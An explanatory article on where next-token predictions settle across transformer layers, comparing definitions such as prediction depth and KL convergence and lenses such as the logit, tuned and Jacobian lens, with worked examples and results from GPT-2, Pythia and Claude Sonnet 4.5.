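# Where predictions become final across transformer layers, and how much late computation is redundant

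## What does it mean for a prediction to become final inside a transformer?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes in text and outputs a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. It processes the text through a stack of layers (12 in the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, 96 in GPT-3) and computes the prediction from the vector that leaves the last layer. Researchers have long wondered whether the prediction is already there some layers earlier. If it is, the remaining layers may be doing little, and perhaps a model could do without them. But "already there" has at least four meanings in this research, and the layer where a prediction becomes final can differ between them, even for the same model and sentence.

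### From text to probabilities

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. The model first looks up a vector for each token in the text, its embedding, which in the largest GPT-2 is a list of 1,600 numbers. Each layer then adds something to that vector. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the step as

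h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l))

where h(l) is the vector after l layers and F is whatever the next layer computes from it. Each layer has its own F. The usual name for this running total is the residual stream, and there is one at every token position. It does no processing of its own. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: layers read from it and write to it, and what one layer writes stays there unless another layer actively cancels it.

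Each layer has two parts, and each part adds its output to the stream. The first part, attention, copies information between positions, so the vector at "is" in "The capital of France is" can take in information from the vector at "France". The second part, the feed-forward network or MLP, works on each position separately. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) describes the design that most current models use, in which each part reads a normalized copy of the stream, rescaled to a standard size. The stream itself stays unnormalized and tends to grow as the layers add to it.

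After the last layer, the model normalizes the stream once more and multiplies it by a final matrix, the unembedding, to get one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Adding 1 to a single token's logit multiplies that token's odds against all the others by e, about 2.7. A layer can therefore make the model much more confident without changing which token is most likely.

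Anyone who wants to say that two such distributions are close needs a measure of closeness, and the standard one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a final distribution P and an earlier distribution Q it is

KL(P‖Q) = the sum, over all tokens, of P × log(P/Q)

With logarithms to base 2 the answer comes out in bits. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose there are only two outcomes, "Paris" and "anything else". The final layer gives them 0.80 and 0.20, and the layer before gives them 0.55 and 0.45. Then

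KL = 0.80 × log₂(0.80/0.55) + 0.20 × log₂(0.20/0.45) = 0.432 − 0.234 ≈ 0.20 bits

Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.23 bits, so KL divergence isn't symmetric and isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. In *interpreting GPT*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2020) plotted the KL divergence between each layer of GPT-2 and the output, and at first read the plots as a path that jumps away from the input and then smoothly approaches the answer. After a reader's comment, nostalgebraist added a correction, because KL values do not measure lengths along any path.

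### Why a middle layer might have a prediction, and why it might not

Apply the update rule repeatedly and the last vector becomes a plain sum:

h(L) = h(l) + (the outputs of every layer after l)

So the vector in the middle of the stack is a partial sum of the vector at the top. It has the same length, so the unembedding can be applied to it. The unembedding is also linear, so a token's final score, setting normalization aside, is the sum of what each layer contributed to it. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) start from this in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, treating the stream as a distribution over the vocabulary that changes from layer to layer, and each MLP output as an addition to the scores that produce that distribution. Normalization complicates the sum somewhat, because the scaling factor depends on the whole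 vector and so differs between the middle and the end.

Reading off such an intermediate distribution requires a lens, which the next section describes. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) notes that using the simplest lens amounts to assuming that all remaining layers contribute zero.

Training may also push layers towards this kind of gradual improvement. If each layer's addition is small, the final loss (the training penalty for a bad prediction) is approximately the loss read at layer l, plus one term for each later layer. That term is the inner product of the layer's output with the gradient of the loss, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training lowers the total, so it should favour outputs that point against the gradient. Belrose and colleagues found that in Pythia 6.9B, an open model with 32 layers, the cosine between output and gradient was negative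 at least 95% of the time at every layer. The cosines never exceeded 0.05 in size, though they were far larger than random vectors of that dimension would give. The layers' outputs therefore tend to reduce the loss, but most of each output lies in directions unrelated to the gradient.

The argument shows only a tendency. The training loss depends only on the final distribution, so it doesn't reward a readable answer at layer 5. nostalgebraist imagines a model that performs the same computation as GPT-2, except that each layer first rotates the vector it receives in some arbitrary way. All the information would survive and the output would be the same, but applying the unembedding to a middle layer would return nonsense. nostalgebraist suggests two reasons why real models mostly avoid this, though neither guarantees it. Because each layer adds to the stream, leaving it unchanged is the easy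 default, and the usual penalty on large weights encourages a model to spread a change over many layers.

Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, gives evidence that the freedom is real. Oskin trained several 12-layer models of GPT-2's smallest size that differed only in their random seed. At every layer, what attention wrote to the stream was at 75 to 96 degrees to the final scores, so it contributed almost nothing that the unembedding could pick up. When Oskin aligned two of the models by their unembeddings, the directions holding their middle-layer content were still about 90 degrees apart, no closer than unrelated directions would be. Models that expressed answers in the same way therefore stored the work leading up to them in unrelated ways. These models are small, and angles near 90 degrees are easy to over-interpret in high dimensions, as Oskin acknowledges, though the main measurements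 use matched controls. Still, it seems safest to treat "what layer 5 predicts" as depending on both the model and the method chosen to read it.

### Four definitions and one example

Suppose an 8-layer model has to complete "The capital of France is", and a lens gives the readings below. The example and its numbers are invented, but the very common words in the early layers imitate real models. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) reports that the top guesses in early layers are mostly high-frequency tokens, and interprets them as statistical guesses made before much context is available. The last column gives the KL divergence from the final output, treating all tokens other than "Paris" as a single outcome.

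| After layer | Top guess | Probability of "Paris" | KL from final output (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | 0.01 | 4.60 |
| 2 | the | 0.01 | 4.60 |
| 3 | a | 0.02 | 3.80 |
| 4 | city | 0.05 | 2.75 |
| 5 | Paris | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| 6 | located | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| 7 | Paris | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 8 | Paris | 0.80 | 0 |

#### First appearance: layer 5

Under the loosest definition, a prediction becomes final at the first layer whose top guess matches the model's final answer, which is layer 5 here. That layer is easy to spot in a plot, but the definition counts a match even if the next layer overturns it. It also counts coincidental matches. If the final answer had been "the", the definition would give layer 1, because early layers guess "the" for almost anything.

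#### Prediction depth: layer 7

Under a stricter definition, a prediction becomes final at the first layer from which the top guess never changes again. "Paris" loses its place at layer 6 and regains it for good at layer 7, so its prediction becomes final at layer 7. The term prediction depth comes from *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021), which studied image classifiers. The paper had no unembedding to apply at the middle layers, so it compared an image's internal vector at each layer with those of the training images and let the 30 nearest ones vote on the class. An image's prediction depth is the first layer from which every vote matches the network's final answer. Belrose and colleagues applied the idea to language models, using a lens instead of the nearest-neighbour vote.

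The same notion goes by other names. Geva and colleagues speak of a saturation event, in which a layer promotes the eventual winner to first place and it stays there to the end. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026), on models for tabular data, has "stabilization depth" and a compact formula for it:

s = the smallest l such that guess(k) = guess(L) for every k ≥ l

The formula compares each layer's top guess with the model's own final guess, right or wrong, so a model that confidently answered "Lyon" would also have a prediction depth. Prediction depth can only be determined after running all the layers. In the example, you can't tell from the top guess alone at layer 5 that layer 6 will change it, or at layer 7 that layer 8 won't.

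Reported averages also depend on which tokens a study includes. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024) defines saturation as happening before the last layer, and analyses only tokens whose top guess settles within the first 85% of layers. This suits a study of what happens after saturation, but in an 8-layer model the cutoff falls at 6.8, which would exclude the "Paris" example.

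#### Convergence of the distribution: layer 8

Between layers 7 and 8, "Paris" remains the top guess while its probability rises from 0.55 to 0.80. This makes no difference to a program that always prints the most likely token, but if the program samples tokens according to their probabilities, the chance of printing something other than "Paris" falls from 45% to 20%.

Under a definition that covers the whole distribution, a prediction therefore becomes final at the layer where the KL divergence from the final output falls below some tolerance and stays below it. With a tolerance of 0.1 bits, that is layer 8, the only row that qualifies. The two-outcome figure of 0.20 bits at layer 7 is a lower bound, because differences in how probability is divided among the tokens grouped as "everything else" can only increase the divergence.

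The weakness is that somebody has to choose the tolerance. At 0.25 bits, layer 7 might pass, depending on those other tokens. The words "and stays below it" also matter, because by the table's two-outcome figures a tolerance of 1 bit would admit layer 5, reject layer 6 and admit layer 7. Prediction depth needs no tolerance, which is probably part of its appeal, but it ignores everything below first place. Lioubashevski and colleagues show a case from the 48-layer GPT-2 in which the top token ("toy") settles at layer 44, the runner-up ("ball") at 45 and the third choice ("ribbon") at 46. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026), a study of protein models, reports agreement on the top guess alongside KL divergence because probability can shift a good deal without the top guess changing.

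#### Removability: no answer from the table

Under the most practical definition, a prediction becomes final at the layer after which deleting computation doesn't change it. The table can't identify that layer, because every row comes from a run with all eight layers active. Layer 7 computed its output from a stream that already contained layer 6's contribution, so without layer 6 it would receive a different input and might write something different. The table is equally consistent with two outcomes of removing layer 6. "Paris" might end up at 0.90 because layer 6 was only interfering, or it might never recover because layer 7 depended on something layer 6 wrote in directions the lens doesn't detect.

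One partial exception applies when the readings come from the model's own final normalization and unembedding. Removing every layer after layer 7 would then, by construction, make the model output row 7 for this token. The exception is only partial because stopping early also affects later tokens. If the model stops after layer 5 for this token but runs in full for the tokens that follow, their attention in layers 7 and 8 will need vectors at this position that the model never computed.

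So a deletion test has to specify what should stay the same. Csordás and colleagues skipped layers one at a time in Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on ten grade-school maths problems. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on the computations of the layers above it or on the predictions for later tokens. But for the token the model was predicting at that moment, those late layers mattered about as much as the early ones.

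Deleting a layer can also do little damage long before the model has formed a prediction. When Belrose and colleagues removed layers one at a time from Pythia 6.9B, only removing the first did serious harm, but this doesn't show that the model's prediction was final at layer 2.

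## How can a prediction be read from a middle layer?

The table for "The capital of France is" relies on reading a distribution after every layer, but a real model computes only one, after the last layer. To get a distribution from layer 5, researchers put that layer's vector through the model's own output step, sometimes correcting the vector first. These methods are called lenses, and different lenses can produce very different distributions from the same vector.

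### The logit lens

The logit lens makes no correction at all:

LogitLens(h(l)) = softmax(W_U · Norm(h(l)))

W_U is the unembedding matrix, and Norm is the final normalization. The formula needs no training, and at the last layer it gives the model's actual output.

nostalgebraist introduced it in *interpreting GPT*. GPT-2 uses one matrix both to turn tokens into vectors and to turn vectors into scores, so nostalgebraist could check whether a middle vector looked more like the input token or more like the output. The expected pattern was a gradual switch from one to the other. Instead, the reading after the very first layer already looked more like the final output. The guesses along the way were often wrong in sensible ways. After "model with 175", where the text continued with "billion", an intermediate guess was "million", though GPT-2 ended up predicting a comma.

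nostalgebraist's two reasons why this works, as mentioned earlier, are that layers add to the stream (residual connections) and that training penalizes large weights (weight decay). The penalty grows with the square of each weight, so a weight of 4 in one layer costs 16 units, while weights of 1 in four layers cost 4 in total.

nostalgebraist also warned that the lens shows only part of what the vectors contain. One test text used the word "plasma" twice, in the same phrase. GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the lens showed it only in the very last layers, and until then the word ranked low. The model must have kept the word somewhere. A follow-up plot suggests where, because the vectors at the first "plasma" preserved the word strikingly well, and attention could have fetched it from there late in the stack. A lens reads one position at a time, so it misses an answer that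 is waiting at another.

### Failures on other models

The lens works better on GPT-2 than on some other models. nostalgebraist got nothing useful from it on GPT-Neo, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, and then tried a variant that runs the middle vector through the model's last layer before unembedding it. This helped only in part, and Belrose and colleagues still found no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, two other open models, the lens's top guess in more than half of the layers was often the input token, the most recent word in the input, which isn't a plausible continuation.

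The logit lens's readings can be biased even where they look sensible. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's distribution and the model's final distribution over many texts, then measured the KL divergence between the two averages. An unbiased lens would score zero, however uncertain its individual predictions were. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens scored around 4 to 5 bits. At 4 bits, the lens's average probability for a typical token from the final output is too low by a factor of 2⁴, or 16. By the same measure, the outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, a small and a large model from the same family, differed by only 0.0068 bits, a factor of about 1.005.

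A bias of this size undermines a popular reading of the logit lens as a record of beliefs that change as evidence comes in. An observer shouldn't be able to predict which way a rational agent's beliefs will move, but someone who knows which tokens the logit lens underrates can expect their probabilities to rise in later layers. Much of the apparent change from layer to layer may therefore be the bias shrinking.

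### Building the tuned lens

The logit lens treats the total output of the later layers as zero. But those layers may add roughly the same thing to every vector they receive. The final normalization and unembedding were trained only on vectors that include this addition, so leaving it out can produce nonsense. Belrose and colleagues therefore first replaced the zero with a learned constant vector, b(l), for each layer.

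A constant can't help if the coordinates themselves change with depth, and there are signs that they do. A few dimensions of the stream vary far more than the rest, and these outliers are unevenly spread over the layers. In Pythia 12B, layer 4 introduces two of them. With those two removed, the pattern of which dimensions vary together (the covariance) still drifts steadily as layers get further apart, and it often changes sharply at the last one. The second repair is therefore a learned matrix, A(l), that converts layer l's coordinates into those of the final layer:

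TunedLens(h(l)) = LogitLens(A(l) · h(l) + b(l))

An affine map multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a constant offset. Training starts from the identity matrix, so the lens begins close to a logit lens and moves away from it only where that improves the match.

Belrose and colleagues trained the map to match the model's own final distribution rather than the actual next token in the text. They did this by minimizing the KL divergence from the final distribution to the lens's output. Suppose the model's final prediction is "Lyon" where the text has "Paris". Training on the text would reward the map for picking up any trace of "Paris" in the vector, including information the model never uses. With the model's output as the target, the map does best by predicting "Lyon", so it gains nothing from extracting information that the model doesn't use.

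Training the maps takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and Belrose and colleagues could fit a full set in under an hour on one machine with eight graphics processors. The maps are small because the unembedding stays fixed. For the largest GPT-2, each map's matrix has 1,600 × 1,600, or 2.6 million, entries, while each layer's new unembedding would have 50,257 × 1,600, or about 80 million. New unembeddings also took longer to train and often gave worse predictions.

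The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted text better at every depth. Its maps also seem to capture something stable about the model. A map fitted to one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers with a modest loss in performance, and maps fitted to LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from it by further training. On one of two test sets, the LLaMA lens was at worst 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's output than a lens trained on Vicuna. On the other, the two lenses did not differ significantly.

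### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose the stream has only two dimensions and the vocabulary only three tokens, and leave out normalization. The unembedding scores a vector (x, y) as follows:

- "Paris" gets x
- "the" gets y
- "Lyon" gets −x − y

Suppose also that the layers after the middle one rotate every vector a quarter-turn clockwise, which takes (x, y) to (y, −x), and then add (1, 0). The table shows how this model processes two texts.

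| Text | Middle vector | Logit lens scores: Paris, the, Lyon | Logit lens guess | Final vector | Final scores: Paris, the, Lyon | Final guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is" | (−1, 2) | −1, 2, −1 | the | (3, 1) | 3, 1, −4 | Paris |
| "She opened" | (−3, −1) | −3, −1, 4 | Lyon | (0, 3) | 0, 3, −3 | the |

The middle vectors contain all the information needed for the right answers, but the logit lens gets both wrong with high confidence. In the first row, it gives "the" a probability of e² / (e² + 2e⁻¹), or 91%.

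A learned offset alone can't repair this. Call it (c, d). For the first text, "Paris" beats "the" only if −1 + c > 2 + d, so c − d must be more than 3. For the second, "the" beats "Paris" only if −1 + d > −3 + c, so c − d must be less than 2. No offset does both. An affine map handles both at once:

A = [0 1; −1 0], b = (1, 0)

For the first text, A · (−1, 2) = (2, 1), and adding b gives (3, 1), the true final vector. For the second, A · (−3, −1) = (−1, 3), and adding b gives (0, 3).

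The repair is perfect only because the example's later layers treat every text alike. The effect of real layers depends on the vector and, through attention, on other positions, so the best affine map can only approximate that effect on average over many texts.

Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, fitted similar maps at about the same time, using ordinary linear regression without an offset. Their maps run from any layer to any later one, so they can replace a block of middle layers as well as all the remaining layers. The regression minimizes the distance between vectors, whereas the tuned lens is trained to match output distributions. In the 48-layer GPT-2, the top prediction matched the model's final one more often at every layer when the vector was mapped first, by more than 20 percentage points up to layer 44. In BERT, a model that fills in masked words,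 predictions read directly from the first ten layers almost never matched the final ones, while those read from mapped vectors sometimes did.

### Does the model use what the lens reads?

A learned map might rely on patterns in the vectors that play no part in the model's own computation. To check this, Belrose and colleagues looked for the directions in the stream that matter most to the tuned lens and then tested whether they matter to the model. They call the search causal basis extraction. It defines the influence of a direction v as

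influence(v) = average KL(lens(h) ‖ lens(h with v erased))

Erasing v means setting the vector's component along v to its average over a dataset, rather than to zero, which could push the vector outside the range the model normally works in. An optimizer finds the direction with the greatest influence, then the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. The experimenters then erase each of these directions in the model's own stream, let the remaining layers run, and measure how much the output changes.

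At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions' effects on the lens's output and on the model's output had a Spearman correlation of 0.89. This measure compares rankings, and 1 would mean that the directions ranked in the same order for both. No direction had a large effect on the lens and a small effect on the model. The model was somewhat more sensitive than the lens, and even the least influential directions changed its output by at least 0.002 bits.

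The lens and the model can depend on the same direction but respond to it in opposite ways, so a second test compared their responses. Belrose and colleagues took the ten most influential directions at each layer of Pythia 160M and replaced the vector's components along them with those from another, randomly chosen text. They then measured how similarly the lens's distribution and the model's output shifted, which they call stimulus-response alignment. Alignment rose with depth, and at every layer it was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

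These results make it unlikely that the tuned lens relies on irrelevant correlations, but they don't show that the answer it gives is already in the vector. Suppose one coordinate of the stream, x, is 1 when the text is a request for the capital of France and 0 otherwise, and layer 6 adds 4 to the score of "Paris" if x is above 0.5. After layer 5, the stream contains the question but not the answer. A map trained to match the final output will still learn to add 4x to the score of "Paris", because that equals what layer 6 adds for every text. The tuned lens will therefore give "Paris" at layer 5, before layer 6 has computed it.

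The lens will also pass both tests. Erasing x sets it to its average, say 0.1, which is below the threshold. The model then loses its entire boost for "Paris", and the lens's boost shrinks from 4 to 0.4. The model and the lens depend on the same direction, and erasing it changes their outputs in the same way, even though the model doesn't compute "Paris" until layer 6.

### Decoding an answer and deciding on it

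In that example, the answer is decodable after layer 5, meaning that a simple map can recover it. This doesn't mean that the prediction is final by then. For that, the stream must contain the answer itself, and the remaining layers must keep it in first place. No lens can establish the second condition, because a lens replaces the remaining layers instead of running them.

Kongmanee (2025) points out in *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers* that a poor logit-lens reading doesn't show that the answer is missing from a layer, since another method might still extract it. The "plasma" text and the rotated example are both cases of this. A good logit-lens reading is more informative than a successful probe, which is a classifier trained to find a chosen property in a layer's vectors. Because these vectors have over a thousand dimensions, a probe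 can succeed on an easy task almost regardless of what the model does. The logit lens can't search for a direction that works, because the unembedding fixes in advance which direction counts as "Paris".

A bad logit-lens reading is only weak evidence that a layer lacks a prediction. The tuned lens is a sound way to measure how well the final output can be forecast from a given layer, but a good reading is only weak evidence that the model has already formed the prediction by that layer.

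### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced a lens for seeing the intermediate steps in a model's computation that don't appear in its output. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the lens for an open Qwen model, gives the example of asking how many legs the animal that spins webs has. To answer "eight", the model first has to identify the animal as a spider, a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer.

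The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, doesn't learn from examples of middle and final vectors. It measures what happens to the final vector when somebody nudges the middle one very slightly. The Jacobian is the table of all those effects: its entry in row i and column j gives the change in coordinate i of the final vector per unit of change in coordinate j of the middle one. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this table over a thousand prompts, over positions t in each prompt, and over the same and all later positions t′:

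J(l) = average of ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(l, t), for t′ ≥ t

JLens(h(l)) = softmax(W_U · Norm(J(l) · h(l)))

If J(l) is the identity matrix, the J-lens is the logit lens. In the two-dimensional example, J is exactly A, because the later layers turn a nudge along with everything else. The offset b drops out, because those layers add the same constant with or without the nudge. The J-lens reads (2, 1) and (−1, 3) for the two texts and correctly predicts "Paris" and "the". In the threshold example, it gives a different result from the tuned lens. A slight nudge to x, from 1 to 1.01 or from 0 to 0.01, doesn't cross 0.5 and so changes nothing, which is why the J-lens correctly finds no "Paris" at layer 5.

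*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a public review that Anthropic requested, explains the difference similarly. A regression finds the best guess about the final layer given the model's context, such as basketball, so it picks up whatever the later layers usually compute in that context. A tiny nudge is too small to trigger that computation.

Comparisons by Gurnee and colleagues on Claude Sonnet 4.5 support this. One prompt required the model to identify Mars from a description and use that to reach the answer, "red". The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increased. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below 58% of the model's depth it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% onward, with "Mars" ranked lower. On each of six sets of prompts with a known but unstated intermediate step, the J-lens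 recovered that step most reliably. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on two of the sets.

Interventions supported the same conclusion. On the multi-step prompts, erasing the J-lens direction for an unspoken step changed the model's output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as erasing the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. Swapping one step for another along J-lens directions also changed the model's top prediction to the matching answer much more often than swapping along the other lenses' directions.

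The J-lens is still not the right tool for finding where a prediction settles. It was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the model's next token, and through most of the layers its predictions were further from the model's output than even the logit lens's. The tuned lens was the best at every depth, as expected from its training. Gurnee and colleagues consider the J-lens's poor forecasts a feature, because they built it to show what a layer's vector disposes the model to say, now or later. According to the review, most of its advantage over the logit lens comes from including later positions, since versions restricted to the current position scored only mildly better than the logit lens. The review replicated the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, but says the lens is likely to miss some concepts and show others that aren't there.

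A lens that reads a model's predictions better doesn't always help control its output. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested both lenses on another model, Minerva-7B. In the later middle layers, the J-lens detected far more suppressed answers than the logit lens. But erasing a false answer's direction made the response worse in 3 of 25 cases, and the paper concludes that the J-lens is mainly useful for reading. Eighteen of the 25 prompts were framed in the same way, so the sample is too narrow to overturn the Sonnet results.

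*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found a similar split for the tuned lens. Steering means adding a vector to the stream to push the output towards some answer, and the paper tested ways to choose the layer where this works best. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the layer with the highest logit-lens score was the best or nearly the best for four of five families of tasks. The tuned lens picked such a layer for only one. On analogies, it picked a layer where steering had 8% of the best achievable effect. The paper's explanation is that steering vectors act in the stream's own coordinates, which the logit lens reads.

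### What early tuned-lens readings mean

The new comparisons also cast doubt on Gupta and colleagues' view that the very common words the tuned lens shows in early layers are the model's own first guesses. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's matrix was almost exactly the identity, and its advantage over the logit lens came from the offset alone. The offset is the same for every text, so if it dominates the reading, the common words come from the lens and carry no information about the particular vector being read.

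Gupta and colleagues had already offered three arguments against the worry that their tuned lens might favour common words. The average probability the lens gives each token in early layers matches the average in the final output, so the lens isn't inflating common tokens. Lenses trained the same way at later layers don't produce so many common words. And when they retrained the lens for Pythia 6.9B and cut the contribution of "the" to the loss by a factor of 1,000, "the" was still the second most frequent top guess in early layers.

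The first two arguments don't establish that the reading depends on the text. A lens whose offset only encoded how often each word occurs would also match the final averages perfectly, and its offset would also matter less at later layers, where the vectors carry more information. The retraining experiment is stronger evidence, but it tests this only indirectly, by checking whether the loss gives common words too much weight. Gurnee and colleagues removed the offset for Sonnet, but the two groups studied different models, so removing it from the Pythia lenses would be a more direct check.

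Both groups agree that early layers hold little readable information about the next token. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the logit lens, tuned lens and J-lens almost never gave the same top guess, and the J-lens was about as noisy as the logit lens. It seems safer to treat an early tuned-lens guess as an estimate based on little information than as the model's own preliminary prediction.

### Reading more than single tokens

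All the lenses described so far output single tokens, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, lists as one of their shared limitations. An intermediate result such as "twenty-two" may have its own direction in the residual stream but no token of its own. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) is one of several attempts to extend the J-lens to longer expressions.

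Other methods don't limit the possible readings to entries in the vocabulary. Patchscopes, described in *Lenses* (Goswami and Bompilwar, 2024), inserts a middle vector into a second prompt and lets a model continue from there in ordinary text. For instance, the vector for "UK" might produce a description of a country. But when the continuation makes no sense, it is hard to tell whether the problem is the original vector, the model that continues the text, or the wording of the second prompt.

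In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) compare a vector with other vectors from the same model. They ran about three million image captions through a language model and stored the vectors for each word in context at eight layers. To interpret a new vector from any layer, they find its nearest neighbours in this collection and read the captions those neighbours came from. They built the method for models that take in images, where each patch of an image enters the stream as a vector that doesn't come from a word. The vector for a patch showing part of a tower might be nearest to the vector for "clocks" in a caption about a stone tower with gold clocks.

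Averaged over 15 models and all the layers studied, LatentLens gave an interpretable reading for 68% of image patches, compared with 24% for the logit lens. GPT-5 judged interpretability and agreed substantially with human raters on a sample of 1,020 cases. The logit lens did worst in the early layers, so much of what looked like noise there was meaningful content in a form that the unembedding can't decode. But LatentLens doesn't produce a distribution over next tokens, so it can show what a layer represents but not how close the model is to its final prediction.

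## At which layer does the next token settle?

On ordinary text, lenses usually show the top prediction settling in the last quarter of the layers, and the last layer is often the most common settling point. But some tokens in the same model settle as early as the first layer. The answer also depends on the lens and on the definition of "settled". Three measures applied to one model can disagree by more than a quarter of its layers.

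### GPT-2's guesses, layer by layer

The earliest evidence comes from plots of single passages. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist traced the predictions of the largest GPT-2, a 48-layer model, across its layers on part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract. After "an aut", an early top guess was "oreceptor", which completes a term from neuroscience. Later layers replaced it with the correct "oregressive".

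nostalgebraist also plotted the rank of the model's eventual answer at each layer, and this gives a different impression. In most cases that answer was close to the top of the list of 50,257 tokens by the middle layers, even where another token still held first place. Judged by rank, GPT-2 often seems nearly finished halfway up the stack, when its top guess may still be wrong.

Some predictions settled late by either measure even though a reader would find them trivial, such as the copied word "plasma" in the text described earlier. nostalgebraist found this surprising, since a simple rule to keep repeating text that seems to be repeating would have been enough. In another text that repeated itself, the lower half of the stack showed no sign of the pattern even after several repetitions.

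### When the top guess locks in

Geva and colleagues counted how often this happens at each layer. They took 10,000 examples from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and ran them through two models: a 24-layer GPT-2, and WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on other text from the same collection. For each example they recorded the saturation event, the layer at which the eventual winner takes first place for good. Adding up their counts gives the share of examples whose top guess has locked in by each point:

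| Point in the stack | GPT-2 (24 layers) | WikiLM (16 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 6% | 29% |
| One half | 12% | 35% |
| Three quarters | 27% | 54% |
| Next-to-last layer | 66% | 85% |

In GPT-2, the prediction settles only at layer 23 or later for about half the examples, and 34% need all 24 layers. Predictions in WikiLM settle much earlier, with almost 14% of examples settling at layer 3, more than at any other layer except the last. The paper suggests that GPT-2's predictions may settle later because they are spread over more layers. But the two models also differ in their training text, and WikiLM predicts whole words from a vocabulary of 267,744, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of depth.

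Geva and colleagues also studied what moves a token into first place. An MLP's output is a weighted sum of thousands of fixed vectors, each of which raises or lowers every token's score. In 2,000 examples, they examined the ten vectors that contributed most to each output. When the token that GPT-2 finally predicted took first place, the strongest of the ten raised its score by 8.5 on average. For tokens that were losing first place, the strongest raised the score by 4.0 and the average effect was close to zero. So tokens mostly lost first place because another token's score rose more, not because their own scores fell. A token stays first only if no later layer raises another token's score enough to overtake it, and nothing in this account makes its lead permanent.

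How many tokens count as settled depends on whether the top guess has to stay in first place. *Darkness Visible* (2026) applied the tuned lens to a 12-layer model on 204,800 tokens and recorded the first layer at which the top guess matched the actual next token in the text. The paper calls this "first lock-in", although the guess can still change in later layers. The right answer was in first place at some layer for 47% of tokens, but the model's final output was right for only 39%, so for about 8% the right answer reached first place and later lost it. Some of these early matches are probably luck, since a lens that often guesses common words will sometimes be right.

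### Second place and below

A model that samples its output may choose a token other than the top-ranked one, so it also matters when the lower places in the ranking settle. Lioubashevski and colleagues extended the saturation event to every place, defining the k-th place as settled at the layer after which its token no longer changes. They applied the logit lens to the 48-layer GPT-2 on 60,000 tokens from 100 news articles and followed the top five places. On average, the places settled in order from first to fifth, and the difference between each place and the next was statistically significant.

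The order is much looser for individual tokens. To measure it, they used a strict version of Kendall's tau:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of pairs of places that settle in the expected order, and D is the number of other pairs, including ties. If the first three places settle at layers 44, 45 and 46, all three pairs are in order and τ is 1. If they settle at 44, 45 and 45, two pairs are in order and one is tied, so τ is 1/3. The average τ over the GPT-2 tokens was 0.187, so about 59% of pairs were in order. This tendency is weak but real, since none of 1,000 random shuffles of the layers produced an average that high. Values were similar for an image classifier (0.149) and a speech recognition model (0.210).

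The sample also left out tokens whose top guess settled in the last 15% of layers. In the 24-layer GPT-2 that Geva and colleagues studied, the same cutoff would keep only a little over a third of the examples. The ordered pattern may therefore describe a minority of tokens, those whose top guess settles unusually early.

Lioubashevski and colleagues interpret the order as a series of separate tasks, in which the model first determines the top token, then switches to the second, and so on. A simple classifier could identify from a layer's vector which rank the model was supposedly determining, with 91% accuracy where chance was 20%.

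One test of the switch moved vectors between positions. It used pairs of nearby positions in the same text where GPT-2 ended up with the same top guess but settled on it at least ten layers apart. In one pair, the model predicted "artist" after both "wanted" and "the", settling at layer 25 in the first case and at layer 40 in the second. Putting the vector that left layer 25 at "wanted" into layer 26 at "the" made the top guess at "the" settle at layer 26. Over 200 pairs, vectors from the settling layer or later usually caused this earlier settling, while vectors from earlier layers almost never did.

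Most of this has a simpler explanation. A vector taken after the settling layer already has "artist" in first place, so the layers above should keep it there, as they did at the original position. A vector taken before that layer would normally settle a few layers later. The experiment would probably give the same result even if there were no switch.

The order in which ranks settle also follows partly from the definition. When the leader and the runner-up swap places, first and second place both change at that layer. Second place can settle before first only in unusual cases, such as when a token jumps from third to first and the old leader drops to third. Scores also tend to be further apart at the top of a long list than lower down, so a change of the same size is more likely to reorder the fourth and fifth tokens than the first and second.

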